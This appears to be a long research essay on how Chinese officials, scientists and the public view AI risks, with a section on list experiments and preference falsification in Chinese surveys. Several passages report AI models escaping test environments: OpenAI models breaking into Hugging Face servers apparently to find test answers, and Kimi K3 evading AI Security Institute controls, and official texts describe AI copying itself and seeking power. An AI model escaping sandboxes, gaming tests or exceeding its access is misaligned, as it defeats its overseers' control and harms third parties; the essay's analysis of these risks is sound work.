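The survey is also limited because it reached only students who used their university's "Treehole" platform, which is open only to current students, and chose to take part. Corvino and Li paid each respondent 3 to 20 yuan ($0.42 to $2.80) through WeChat, which limits anonymity. About 60% of respondents were men. Neither university publishes its gender balance, so Corvino and Li estimated it from sources such as departmental announcements and blog posts. They found that the sample matched their estimate and left the answers unweighted.

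The April 2024 survey is also more than two and a half years old. Students might rank misaligned AI differently now, after an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and into another company's servers in July 2026.

### A ranking exercise with policy specialists

Sheehan, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, surveyed about a dozen members of China's AI policy community, who inform government regulation and company policy, in early 2024 and again in early 2026. He asked them to rank seven risks by how much each concerned them over the coming decade. AI's effect on jobs rose from sixth in 2024 to second in 2026, just behind misinformation and far ahead of the other risks.

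The other options included catastrophic risk, but Sheehan doesn't give its rank in either year. His other results imply that it was third at best in 2026, far behind the top two. In 2024, it could have had any rank except sixth.

The specialists could rank catastrophic risk in the middle without dismissing it. A ranking shows only relative concern, so catastrophic risk could have dropped down the list even as every participant grew more worried about it, if their worry about jobs grew faster.

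Sheehan calls the exercise "very unscientific". With 12 participants and seven places, one person who moves a risk from bottom to top raises its average position by half a place. A jump of four places probably needs more than one person to change their mind like this, but it could also come from inviting different people, and Sheehan does not say whether the same people took part both times. He also notes that a ranking may not reflect someone's deeply held beliefs.

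He takes the result seriously because official documents changed in the same direction. The safety framework that China's internet regulator sponsored in 2024 was vague about employment, but the 2025 version predicted "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". The government's "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy called for assessing the risk to jobs, and the five-year plan of March 2026 promised to address the problem.

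The specialists seem to have followed the public in worrying about AI's effect on jobs. Several influential members of the policy community independently told Sheehan that the outcry over driverless taxis in Wuhan had changed official thinking. Sheehan believes the Party is now also concerned about the public's anxiety itself. An article in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* argued that both AI and "technological anxiety" must be controllable.

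### Scientists who warn of extinction

A few senior Chinese scientists talk about AI in much the same way as the most alarmed American researchers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that opposes the race to build superintelligence, collected many of their statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI chose the quotations to show that China is willing to coordinate, so they are not a representative sample of Chinese scientific opinion.

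Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the field's highest honor, said in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". He called for attention to existential risks. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the United Nations Security Council in 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. He also signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause and the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. In April 2026, on a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders, Zeng said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk.

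MIRI also lists Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, among those concerned about the deadly potential of superhuman AI, but the evidence for this is thinner. MIRI quotes only one remark by Xue, a complaint on the same panel that existing international agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be. Someone could hold that view without fearing extinction.

Zeng signed up to the pause, but a 2023 poll by the Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence, which Zeng runs, found little support for it among the Chinese public. In the center's survey of Chinese students and scholars in AI-related fields, 76% thought that "strong AI", a loose term covering human-level AI and superintelligence, was achievable. Most did not expect it before 2050. People who think it is that far off have little reason for urgency, but the survey was done before AI's recent rapid progress.

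The scientists alarmed about runaway AI also warn about misuse. In April 2026, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), met Western scientists in London for the fifth round of dialogues they had helped start in 2023. In a joint statement reported in AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they warned that within a year, groups with little technical ability might acquire some of the cyberattack methods that only states have had.

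Yao, Zeng and Xue are among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which MIRI describes as China's own AI safety institute. MIRI says the association began in June 2025, but it may be older, because that is also the month when the Carnegie Endowment published the study MIRI cites. The study's title, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, suggests that the scientists took the initiative. The association gives them a recognized platform, and the state evidently tolerates what they say on it. But the association has no regulatory powers, and its existence doesn't prove that China's leadership shares the founders' fears.

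### How much weight different official texts carry

Official Chinese texts on AI differ a great deal in authority, and quoting them side by side can mislead.

A speech by Xi Jinping, who leads both the Party and the state, carries more authority than anything a ministry or journal publishes. It does not legally bind companies, but officials treat its wording as the line they must follow. Sheehan has argued that such a speech gives everyone below Xi "something to cite", according to the notes to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Nathan Goes to China #3*. Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, and the full English text appeared as Xi (2026), *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*.

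Ministries and regulators turn the general line into detail. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which censors the internet and has written most of the country's AI rules, is the most relevant to loss of control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces the Administration's documents. The Administration's safety frameworks describe risks and recommend responses, while the guidelines on AI agents that it issued with other bodies in May 2026 go further and specify what developers must be able to do. But the Administration may not have the final say on AI policy. Sheehan has heard that around 2023 the leadership gave the job of coordinating it to the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, because it didn't want a regulator focused on control to dominate.

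Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published a signed article in September 2026. It is good evidence of what China's main intelligence agency cares about, but unlike a regulation, it is not binding.

An essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, creates no duties either. The journal explains the Party's thinking to officials, and its editors would not knowingly contradict Xi. In November 2026 it published Qing Yuan (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The byline gives no post or institution. Qing Yuan cites Xi's July speech as the fundamental guide to the subject and repeats parts of it almost word for word.

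The table sets out what these texts, and two others, contain on loss of control.

| Date | Text | Passage on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Ambassador Zhang Jun at the UN Security Council | People must be able to "press the stop button" |
| September 2024 | First safety framework | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control |
| September 2025 | Second safety framework | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; new principle of "preventing loss of control" |
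| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behavior by agents |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech | Countries should keep AI "always under human control" and "forestall loss of control" |
| September 2026 | Chen's article | None in the state newspaper's summary |
| By October 2026 | Newer safety framework | AI may show a self-accelerating trend |
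| November 2026 | Qing Yuan in *Qiushi* | Frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints; a threat to human survival is possible |

The newer framework comes from a newspaper column, Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). The passages become more alarming from top to bottom, but the two most alarming come from a regulator and a journal, and Xi's own words are milder.

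### What Xi, Chen and the *Qiushi* essay say

Risk was the second of Xi's four points in Shanghai, after growth and innovation. He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that people keep control of AI. In the next sentence he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a standard Chinese complaint about American export controls. The phrase about forestalling loss of control comes near the end of the speech. Much of it concerned help for developing countries, including 5,000 training places over five years.

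Xi's mention of loss of control over AI was one phrase in a long speech, but it can matter because of his position. It was his first known mention of that risk for AI in particular, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, in DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. In January, at a Politburo study session, Xi had warned about future technologies in general.

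But Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of "loss of control" for AI in Chinese writing. The term could mean that a machine no longer works as its rules require, or that people can no longer manage it. "Controllable", an older official word, is even vaguer. Arcesati points out that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She doubts that the speech shows a concern with alignment as Western safety researchers understand it. But she sees a possible hint of one in Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, since inherent risks would include flaws in the design of the models.

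Chen warned of different dangers. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarizes his article in a magazine published by the Cyberspace Administration. Chen wrote that hostile forces were using AI to spread political rumors cheaply, and that this threatened China's political and ideological security. He described foreign spies collecting data with AI tools and Chinese users giving sensitive information to foreign AI products. He also warned of AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. According to the Reuters report, he named two American models as threats, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

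In nearly all of these cases, the danger comes from people using AI against China. The full article may mention runaway AI, since a newspaper summary can leave things out, but that was clearly not the minister's main point. Chen also did not want to slow AI down. In the translation by Cowhig (2026), *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, he calls innovation the primary driving force of AI policy and security its baseline.

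Qing Yuan's essay is the most strongly worded of these texts. It discusses deepfakes, automated attacks on water and electricity systems, and autonomous weapons, then presents runaway AI as more alarming than any of them. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay adds that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

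The same post cautions that some may take the essay as the journal's own view, not a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" loosely, as a burst of progress. Even so, the warning about human survival is hard to read as anything else, and the editors did not back away from it. On November 27, 11 days after the essay came out, the journal's website reprinted the passage under another byline, in Shishuo Xinyu (2026), *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?").

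Qing Yuan's recommendations are mild compared with the survival warning. The essay proposes that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. It blames great-power rivalry for the lack of progress on harder subjects, including military AI and joint risk assessment. It also calls for red lines and for keeping AI under human control, but not for slower development. Someone who took the survival warning literally would presumably want to start with more urgent subjects, unless they thought only the less sensitive ones were achievable.

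### Whether elites fear losing control more than the public does

This record could mean that Chinese elites have come to fear loss of control more than ordinary citizens do. That would reverse the pattern in the United States, where the public has been more worried than most politicians. It could also mean that Chinese elites think AI is governable and talk about safety because it helps their diplomacy.

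It is hard to test whether elites are more worried than the public, because nobody has asked both groups the same question. The closest evidence on the public is Tsinghua's 2025 survey, in which uncontrolled AI ranked 13th of 17 threats to China. Yao and Zeng are clearly more worried than the public appears to be in that survey. Sheehan's specialists may not be, since their top two concerns in 2026 were misinformation and jobs, everyday harms that also worry many Chinese citizens, and catastrophic risk ranked well behind. Leaders' texts show that loss of control is on their agenda, but not how they rank it against other threats.

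Timing also complicates the comparison, because the strongest official text came out over a year after that survey and public opinion may have changed in between.

There is good evidence that diplomacy influences what Chinese officials and commentators say about safety. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a cybersecurity test by exploiting a flaw to reach the internet, then broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, apparently to look for the test answers. Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame for AI possibly getting out of control?"), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, called loss of control an increasingly accepted risk and cited the break-in as proof that the American approach, led by the market and inattentive to safety, could send AI off the rails. It also criticized Europe for regulating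 too strictly, which leaves China's approach as the sensible middle.

Xi also used the speech for diplomacy, celebrating the new World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, and promising help to poorer countries. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the DigiChina forum, links the change in tone to the progress of Chinese models. When they lagged behind, officials treated the safety of the most powerful models as a distant concern. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, a government that wants to lead globally has to show it understands other countries' fears.

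But Lu's observation supports both readings. A country whose own models are becoming powerful has more reason both to want to look responsible and to fear those models. In August 2026, according to the Reuters report, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Loss of control is an awkward subject for Chinese propaganda because Chinese models can get around controls too.

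Two further facts are difficult to explain by diplomacy alone. The regulator described AI copying itself and seeking power in September 2024, almost two years before Xi raised the subject in Shanghai, and it did so in technical guidance mainly for Chinese developers, which was poorly suited to impressing foreigners. Warnings about human survival are also not an obvious way to win over developing countries. Corvino and Li note that some observers see Western "doomerism" as a preoccupation of rich countries that might even hold poorer ones back. A government trying only to appeal to developing countries would have talked about access to AI without mentioning extinction.

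The evidence that officials consider AI governable is stronger. CNA's article with the same title as the Reuters report (2026) concludes that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo of The New York Times imagines that Beijing would respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible. This is a natural assumption for a state that has shut down cities and parts of the internet. But such a response might fail against an AI system that had copied itself abroad, which is the scenario in the regulator's 2024 framework.

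Officials can be confident that AI is governable and still worry about it. They have reason to write rules against loss of control if they believe it is possible and preventable, but not if they think it is impossible. Their confidence and worry conflict only if their statements about safety are insincere, and the best test of that is whether China has given up anything for safety.

So far the burdens on developers and the state are small. The May guidelines require developers of agents to improve their safeguards and leave final decisions to users. Lu describes the demands on the underlying models as modest, and Corvino and Li found no major state investment in safety research in 2024. Company leaders are not slowing development. According to jacquesthibs, the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a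 very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Zhong Yan's commentary explicitly rejects halting development.

On this evidence, officials probably believe that AI could escape control, but they rank the danger below falling behind the United States and do not think preventing it requires slowing down. It is unknown whether they fear it more than the Chinese public does, except in the case of a few scientists.

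A decision on open models might reveal more. Chinese companies publish many of their strongest models for anyone to download, and nobody can recall a model once it is released. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects stricter testing before release, although Xi reaffirmed his support for open source in July. Arcesati cites press reports that Beijing may restrict access to some open models, but says it is unclear whether the motive is safety or stopping Chinese technology from leaking abroad. If the government limited open release at home as well as abroad, and gave loss of control as the reason, it would be making a real sacrifice for its stated concern.

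## Experiments on whether Chinese respondents hide their views

Almost every figure on Chinese opinion so far came from asking people directly for their views. Corvino and Li conceded that fear of repercussions may have influenced some of the students they surveyed. Political scientists have tested for that fear for more than a decade, mostly with questions about trust in the government, because the direct answers look implausibly favorable. Nicholson and Huang (2023) report in *Making the List* that 94.6% of Chinese respondents to the 2018 World Values Survey, an academic survey repeated in many countries, said they had a great deal or quite a lot of trust in their national government.

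### Lying, politeness and silence

The economist Timur Kuran developed the idea of preference falsification and later used it to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe, which had looked secure, fell so suddenly in 1989. As *In Search of Self-Censorship* (Shen and Truex, 2020) summarizes the idea, everyone has a private preference, which is what they really think of the government, and a public preference, which is what they let others hear. The private one is effectively fixed at any given moment, but people control the public one. Someone who dislikes the government but praises it to an interviewer is falsifying their preference. If many people do this, each critic may believe they are almost alone, and the government looks stable until something reveals how many critics there are. By some accounts, small protests in Leipzig revealed this to East Germans.

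People also give misleading answers for reasons unrelated to the state. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that a sensitive question produces biased answers only when the respondent has some person or organization in mind, thinks it could learn the answer, thinks they know which answer it prefers, and expects to suffer for giving a different one. The consequence might be harassment or prison for a citizen who fears an authoritarian state, but only embarrassment for a respondent who wants to be polite to an interviewer. In a 1952 American survey, 74% of respondents reported having voted, although official turnout was 63%. Few of those who misreported can have feared punishment by the state. Some had probably forgotten, and others were probably ashamed that they hadn't voted.

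The two motives call for different remedies. An online questionnaire removes the interviewer, and with it the pressure to be polite, but it may increase fear among people who suspect that the government monitors the internet. Chinese respondents could have both motives. Nicholson and Huang point to Chinese norms of deference to authority, which could lead people to praise the central government partly out of politeness. People may also withhold their views because fellow citizens might disapprove. *Reputational Self-Censorship* studies this behavior in political discussions on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu.

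Respondents can also hide a view without stating a false one, by refusing to answer or saying "don't know". Shen and Truex call this self-censorship and treat it as related to preference falsification. But people who have never thought about a question may honestly answer "don't know", so a high refusal rate can reflect either fear or indifference.

### How a list experiment works

A list experiment lets people reveal a sensitive view without telling anyone that they hold it. In an example with invented numbers, researchers want to know how many of 2,000 respondents support the government.

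1. They split the sample at random into a control group and a treatment group of 1,000 people each.
2. They show the control group four harmless statements, such as "I enjoy spicy food", and ask how many each person agrees with, but not which ones. The average is 2.10.
3. They show the treatment group the same four statements plus a fifth, "I support the government", and ask the same question. The average is 2.72.
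4. They subtract. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so the extra 0.62 must come from the fifth statement, and they estimate that 62% of people support the government.

If a list experiment puts support for the government at 62%, and 90% of the same people say they support it when asked directly, the 28-point gap is the estimated overstatement. A person in the treatment group who answers "three" reveals almost nothing about their own view of the government, because many combinations of statements add up to three.

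This privacy makes the estimate much less precise. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 0.045. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about ±9 points, so the true figure probably lies between 53% and 71%. The direct question, put to all 2,000 people, has a margin of just over 1 point. Blair and colleagues calculated that a typical list experiment would need 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000, partly because only half the sample sees the sensitive statement. *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, which corrects their article, reports that a direct question put to 1,000 people has to be off by more than 5.6 points before a list experiment is expected to come closer to the truth.

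People in the treatment group who agree with all five statements also lose their privacy, because their answer reveals that they agree with the sensitive one. This is called a ceiling effect. Those who agree with none reveal that they reject it, which is called a floor effect. In China, rejecting a statement of support is the risky answer, so floor effects matter more. Someone who agrees with nothing on the list may answer "one" to be safe, which inflates the estimate of support. Researchers try to avoid both problems by choosing harmless items so that few people would accept all of them or reject all of them. Nicholson and Huang asked how many groups people trusted, and their list included neighbors, whom most people trust, and drug users, whom hardly anyone trusts.

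### When the gap is not falsification

A gap between the direct answer and the list estimate can also come from the method itself, as experiments in Russia have shown. *Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2022) used surveys of about 1,600 people each, run with the Levada Center, a respected Russian polling organization. In January 2015, people shown a list of three politicians supported 1.11 of them on average, and people shown the same list plus Vladimir Putin supported 1.92. That implied 81% support for Putin, against 86% on a direct question. The small gap could have been due to chance, and the team concluded that Putin's popularity was mostly real.

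When they repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021, the gap was 9 to 23 points. This could mean that many Russians were now pretending to support Putin, or that some people undercount when a list gets longer, an effect called artificial deflation. The team had also run a placebo test, using the late Cuban leader Fidel Castro as the "sensitive" name. Russians have no reason to feign support for Castro, yet 56% supported him when asked directly and only 34% by list. The gap was also 22 points for the former Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. These results suggest artificial deflation. If it was as strong for Putin as for Castro, it explains nearly all of the apparent falsification.

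Frye and colleagues do not know why the deflation grew between 2015 and 2021, and they report that a related project with online samples found the opposite error, an inflated count for Putin. They recommend running placebo tests alongside list experiments on political leaders. A gap of about 20 points in China therefore can't prove preference falsification by itself.

### The Chinese list experiments

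Researchers have run these experiments in China on several kinds of sample. Wenfang Tang, a political scientist, included one in the World Values Survey of 2012–13, a face-to-face survey of a nationally representative sample. Dai (2014) ran an experiment in Beijing and concluded that people there censored themselves. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, put four commonly used questions about support for the regime to an online sample. Nicholson and Huang surveyed 1,602 internet users between April and June 2018, weeks after China removed the term limit on its presidency. In June and November 2020, a private market research firm ran two online surveys for a group of political scientists, each with about 2,000 people and quotas to match the 2010 census on age, gender, income and province. Li, Lü and colleagues (2026), in *The shadow of social desirability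 bias*, analyzed responses from more than 12,000 people to a list experiment in a 2015 face-to-face household survey.

| Study | Date and method | What people judged | Direct question | List estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang | 2012–13, face to face | Trust in central government | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| Li and colleagues | 2014 (direct) and 2015 (list), face to face | Trust in county or district officials | 37.8% | 23.4% | 14 |
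| Robinson and Tannenberg | Online, published 2018 | Four measures of support for the regime | – | – | 16 to 22 |
| Nicholson and Huang | 2018, online | Trust in central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 14 |
| Nicholson and Huang | 2018, online | Trust in local government | 72.3% | 67.0% | 5 |
| Nicholson and Huang | 2018, online | Removing the presidential term limit | 59.6% | 37.0% | 23 |
| Two quota surveys | 2020, online | Support for Xi Jinping's leadership | about 95% | 65–70% | 25 to 30 |
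| Two quota surveys | 2020, online | China's system of government is best | 85–89% | just over 50% | about 35 |

The list estimates are all lower than the direct answers, but the gaps vary widely. Tang's gap is only 4 points, so researchers usually describe the result as showing no preference falsification. Every list estimate in the table for trust in the central government is still well above half.

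Nicholson and Huang's list estimates have wide 95% intervals. Their interval for trust in the central government runs from 56% to 97%, which supports their main conclusion that a majority trusts it. But the interval also contains the direct answer of 90.4%, so respondents may not have overstated their trust. The interval for local government runs from 46% to 88%, so even majority trust is uncertain there. Overstatement is clearest in support for removing the term limit, where the whole interval (18% to 57%) is below the direct answer. Among people who answered "neither support nor oppose" when asked directly about the term limit, the list experiment put support for removal at only about 44%. Some opponents probably chose the neutral option because it was safer.

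Nicholson and Huang use the term-limit result to defend the surveys. They argue that if respondents were willing to reveal doubts about a major decision by Xi when the list format hid their individual answers, they could also have revealed distrust of the central government, and most did not. This is reasonable if people trusted the list equally in both cases.

The 2020 surveys produced the largest gaps. On average, people overstated their support by 25 to 29 points across the questions about it. The researchers treat their list estimates of 50% to 70% as an upper limit on real support, because people answering online may still worry about surveillance. They found that the list estimate was highest for the statement naming Xi and lowest for the one about the system of government, which would fit with some fear remaining. But people could simply like Xi better than the system. The estimates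 could also be too low if Chinese respondents undercount long lists, as Russians appear to.

The same researchers called the Chinese rate of falsification nearly three times the Russian one, based on the 2015 result for Putin. The Russian gaps from 2020 and 2021 are much closer to the Chinese ones, and Frye and colleagues doubt that those gaps measure falsification at all.

In 2020, when the surveys asked directly, only 8% of those unwilling to protest against the government gave fear of the consequences as their reason. The list experiment estimated that nearly 40% of all respondents refrained from protesting out of fear. Undercounting can't easily explain the higher list estimate, because it lowers such estimates.

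Careless answering is a better alternative explanation. People who pick a number at random will, on average, give an answer half an item higher when the list is one item longer. Random answers therefore pull the estimate toward 50%, lowering a figure of 95% and raising one of 8%. But more than half of the sample would have to answer at random to produce the whole gap for Xi, and the results hardly changed when the researchers excluded inattentive respondents. Carelessness probably explains some of the gap, and fear is the most likely reason for much of the rest.

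### A purge in Shanghai

Jiang and Yang (2015), in *Lying or Believing?*, studied falsification without list experiments. On the evening of September 25, 2006, national television announced that the Party had dismissed Chen Liangyu, the Party chief of Shanghai, for corruption. Chen had been popular in the city, and foreign media portrayed his dismissal as part of a power struggle. Interviewers for a national survey happened to be working in Shanghai that month, and they questioned 119 residents before the announcement and 281 after it. Jiang and Yang compared the two groups, using other provinces to account for nationwide changes.

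The researchers divided the survey's questions into two sets. One set openly tested loyalty, with statements such as "Following the government can never be wrong." The other had no obvious right answers and covered how happy people were, whether the courts always sided with the government, and who had gained most in the past ten years. An online test with 311 people confirmed that respondents found the loyalty questions more sensitive.

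After the purge, answers to the loyalty questions in Shanghai became more supportive by about a third of a standard deviation. Over the same period, people's reported happiness fell by half a standard deviation and their belief that the courts were independent fell by about 0.4 standard deviations. Jiang and Yang concluded that people were displaying a loyalty they did not feel. After the purge, but not before it, people also expressed more support than the researchers' model predicted when the interviewer was older, perhaps because they were more likely to mistake an older interviewer for an official.

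This interpretation assumes that the second set of questions measures real support for the Party, but happiness measures that only loosely. Someone who had just seen a powerful politician fall might also sincerely agree, as practical advice, that following the government can never be wrong. The result for older interviewers is the best evidence against this reading, because a sincere answer should not depend on who is asking. Jiang and Yang's most useful finding for interpreting other surveys is that the amount of falsification varies. Shanghai residents' reported trust in the central government fell sharply between two later surveys a year apart, and Jiang and Yang suggest people felt freer to express negative views once political pressure had eased.

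### Silence and reaction times

Shen and Truex used World Values Survey data from many countries to measure how often people refuse to answer political questions. Their index is the share of people who skip three questions about the government, democracy and human rights, minus the share who skip three harmless questions. If 8% skip the political questions and 3% skip the harmless ones, the index is 0.05. The subtraction corrects for people who skip both kinds of question because they find surveys difficult.

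The average self-censorship score was 0.022 in authoritarian countries and 0.014 in full democracies, a difference of less than one percentage point. Singapore and Thailand, among others, showed little sign of self-censorship, but China's scores in 2001, 2007 and 2012 were among the highest of any country in the study. Countries where the ruler faced some kind of election scored 2 to 4 points lower than other authoritarian states, while the harshness of repression made no clear difference. Some of the harshest governments do not allow such surveys, which probably weakens any pattern.

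The index measures how often people skip sensitive questions, so it can't detect someone who answers every question with a lie. Shen and Truex argue that people afraid enough to lie would also skip more questions. By that reasoning, the low scores elsewhere are reassuring, but China's scores suggest that some respondents there may also be lying. Chinese people born in the late 1980s and early 1990s are an exception, because they skipped the sensitive questions about as rarely as people in Western democracies.

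Two other experiments found less evidence of fear. Shen and Truex describe one by Lei and Lu, in which telling people that the Communist Party was connected with a survey did not make their answers more politically correct. *In Government We Trust*, by Huang, Intawan and Nicholson, used a computer test that is meant to reveal people's gut feelings by timing how fast they pair "government" with good or bad words. The Chinese public showed positive gut feelings toward the government, but these were unrelated to the trust people reported when asked. The positive gut feelings suggest that the trust is partly real. However, people may also have learned to associate the government with approved words, and someone worried about surveillance has the same reason to be careful in a timed test as in a questionnaire.

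### Which groups appear supportive

Surveys can still be used to compare groups if everyone overstates their support by the same amount, because the errors cancel out, but the comparison is misleading if some groups overstate more than others. Suppose that 60% of pensioners and 60% of everyone else really trust the government. If 25% of the distrustful pensioners claim to trust it because they depend on it for money, pensioners' reported trust rises to 70%. If only 5% of the other distrustful people claim to trust it, reported trust among non-pensioners rises to 62%. A researcher might conclude from this 8-point gap that pensions increase trust, when pensions had only changed what people were willing to admit.

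Li and colleagues found signs of this. Many scholars believe that China's expansion of health insurance and pensions since the early 2000s raised trust in the government. In a 2014 survey that asked directly, people who received these benefits reported more trust in county officials. In the 2015 list experiment, the relationship disappeared for all three programs, and the slightly negative result for health insurance could have been due to chance. Li and colleagues also reanalyzed Nicholson and Huang's data and found that Confucian values were associated with higher trust in the central government in the direct answers but not in the list experiment.

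Their evidence is weaker because the direct question and the list came from different surveys. They limited the comparison to the 74 prefectures that both surveys covered, but the direct question used a scale from 0 to 10, and they counted 6 or more as trust. The 14-point gap in the table depends on that cutoff, but the disappearance of the welfare effect mostly held when they tried others. Overstatement was similar in size in nearly all the demographic groups they checked, so it is hard to predict from traits like age and education.

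In the 2020 surveys, members of China's Han majority were slightly less likely than ethnic minorities to express support for Xi when asked directly, but about 20 points more supportive in the list experiments. The order probably reversed because minorities, who face more repression, had more reason to hide their views when asked directly.

Researchers disagree about who hides their views most. Jiang and Yang found the most falsification among the wealthy, the highly educated, frequent internet users and state employees. Robinson and Tannenberg found the most among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. Shen and Truex found that rural, less educated and older people refused to answer most often. Li and colleagues suggest that education may explain some of these differences, because people with more education understand a sensitive question and can give a safe answer, while people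 with less may skip it, sometimes because they do not understand it. If so, survey results that leave out people who did not answer can overstate support in both groups, for different reasons.

### Why the studies disagree

The choice of question explains part of the disagreement. In Nicholson and Huang's single sample, the gap ranged from 5 points for local government to 23 for the term limit. Many Chinese people criticize local officials fairly freely, whereas the term limit concerned Xi's own power, so it makes sense that the gap was larger there. Some of the difference could still be chance, because each list estimate has a margin of about 20 points.

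Online panels in China tend to be younger and better educated than the population. If Jiang and Yang are right that educated people hide their views more, these panels overstate the national rate of concealment. The 2020 surveys used quotas, which should have reduced this problem, but they still found the largest gaps.

The gaps grew over time, from 4 points in 2012–13 to more than 25 in 2020. Nicholson and Huang think questions about trust became more sensitive, which would fit the tightening of political control under Xi. But the surveys moved online over the same years, so nobody can separate the two effects. The 2015 household survey is slight evidence that the move online doesn't explain the whole increase. Its interviewers worked face to face, and it still found a 14-point gap, even though it asked about county officials, whom people criticize more readily.

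Online respondents may fear that someone is recording their answers, while in face-to-face interviews some people count the items on their fingers, which lets the interviewer see which ones they accept. Critics of Tang's experiment also object that some of its harmless statements could be checked, and that it had floor and ceiling effects. Respondents who do not believe that the list protects them will give the same safe answer they would give to a direct question, so the experiment will not detect their falsification. Tang's small gap is therefore weaker evidence that respondents are honest than the larger gaps are that respondents hide their views.

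Chance alone could account for several points of difference. A typical list experiment with 2,000 people has a margin of error of about 8 points, so Tang's estimate of 4 points is consistent with a true gap of 10. Blair and colleagues pooled 21 studies of support for authoritarian regimes and found that respondents overstated their support by an average of 14.2 points. They expected about half of such studies to show an overstatement of between 4.5 and 23.9 points, a range that covers most of the Chinese results.

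Chinese people probably overstate their support for the central leadership by 10 to 25 percentage points when asked directly, but a majority probably does support it. Tang's result is the main evidence for a smaller overstatement, and the 2020 surveys are the main evidence for a larger one. These estimates come from questions about leaders and the political system, so they don't carry over directly to answers on a milder subject such as AI.

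## How far Chinese AI surveys represent Chinese opinion

More than 85% of Ipsos's Chinese respondents said that products using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. That figure represents Chinese opinion only if the respondents resemble the population, pollsters can ask what they like, people answer sincerely, and the question measures the opinion that readers infer from the answers. Chinese AI surveys have problems with all four conditions, though some problems are much larger than others.

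### Who answers

Most survey data on Chinese opinion of AI come from opt-in online panels. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) covers 32 countries, and Ipsos says its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than China's population.

This happens because of how panels recruit people. For an academic survey of 4,507 people in mainland China in 2023, the American company Qualtrics recruited mainly through advertisements, pop-ups and "offer walls", pages inside apps that list rewards for completing tasks. It filled quotas for age, gender and region, but the sample still had too many educated city dwellers. Quotas correct only for the traits they cover, so a 30-year-old woman in Sichuan fills the same slot whether she manages a bank branch in Chengdu or farms in the hills. Gillespie and colleagues matched their Chinese sample on the same three traits, so their figures probably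 also over-represent educated city dwellers.

The survey panels probably overstate optimism about AI because they over-represent younger and better-educated people. In Chinese cities, these groups are more likely to use AI products, and people who use AI tend to see more good in it. But the panels also over-represent office workers and recent graduates, whose jobs today's AI threatens most, so the surveys may overstate worry about jobs as well.

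Unrepresentative sampling could inflate the Chinese figure considerably, but a rough calculation suggests that it can't explain the whole gap with the United States. Suppose that the panel accurately represents two-thirds of Chinese adults and that the other third are evenly split on AI. The national share with a positive view would then be about 73% instead of 85%. Even if nobody in the missing third had a positive view, the national share would be 57%, still well above the American figure of under 45%.

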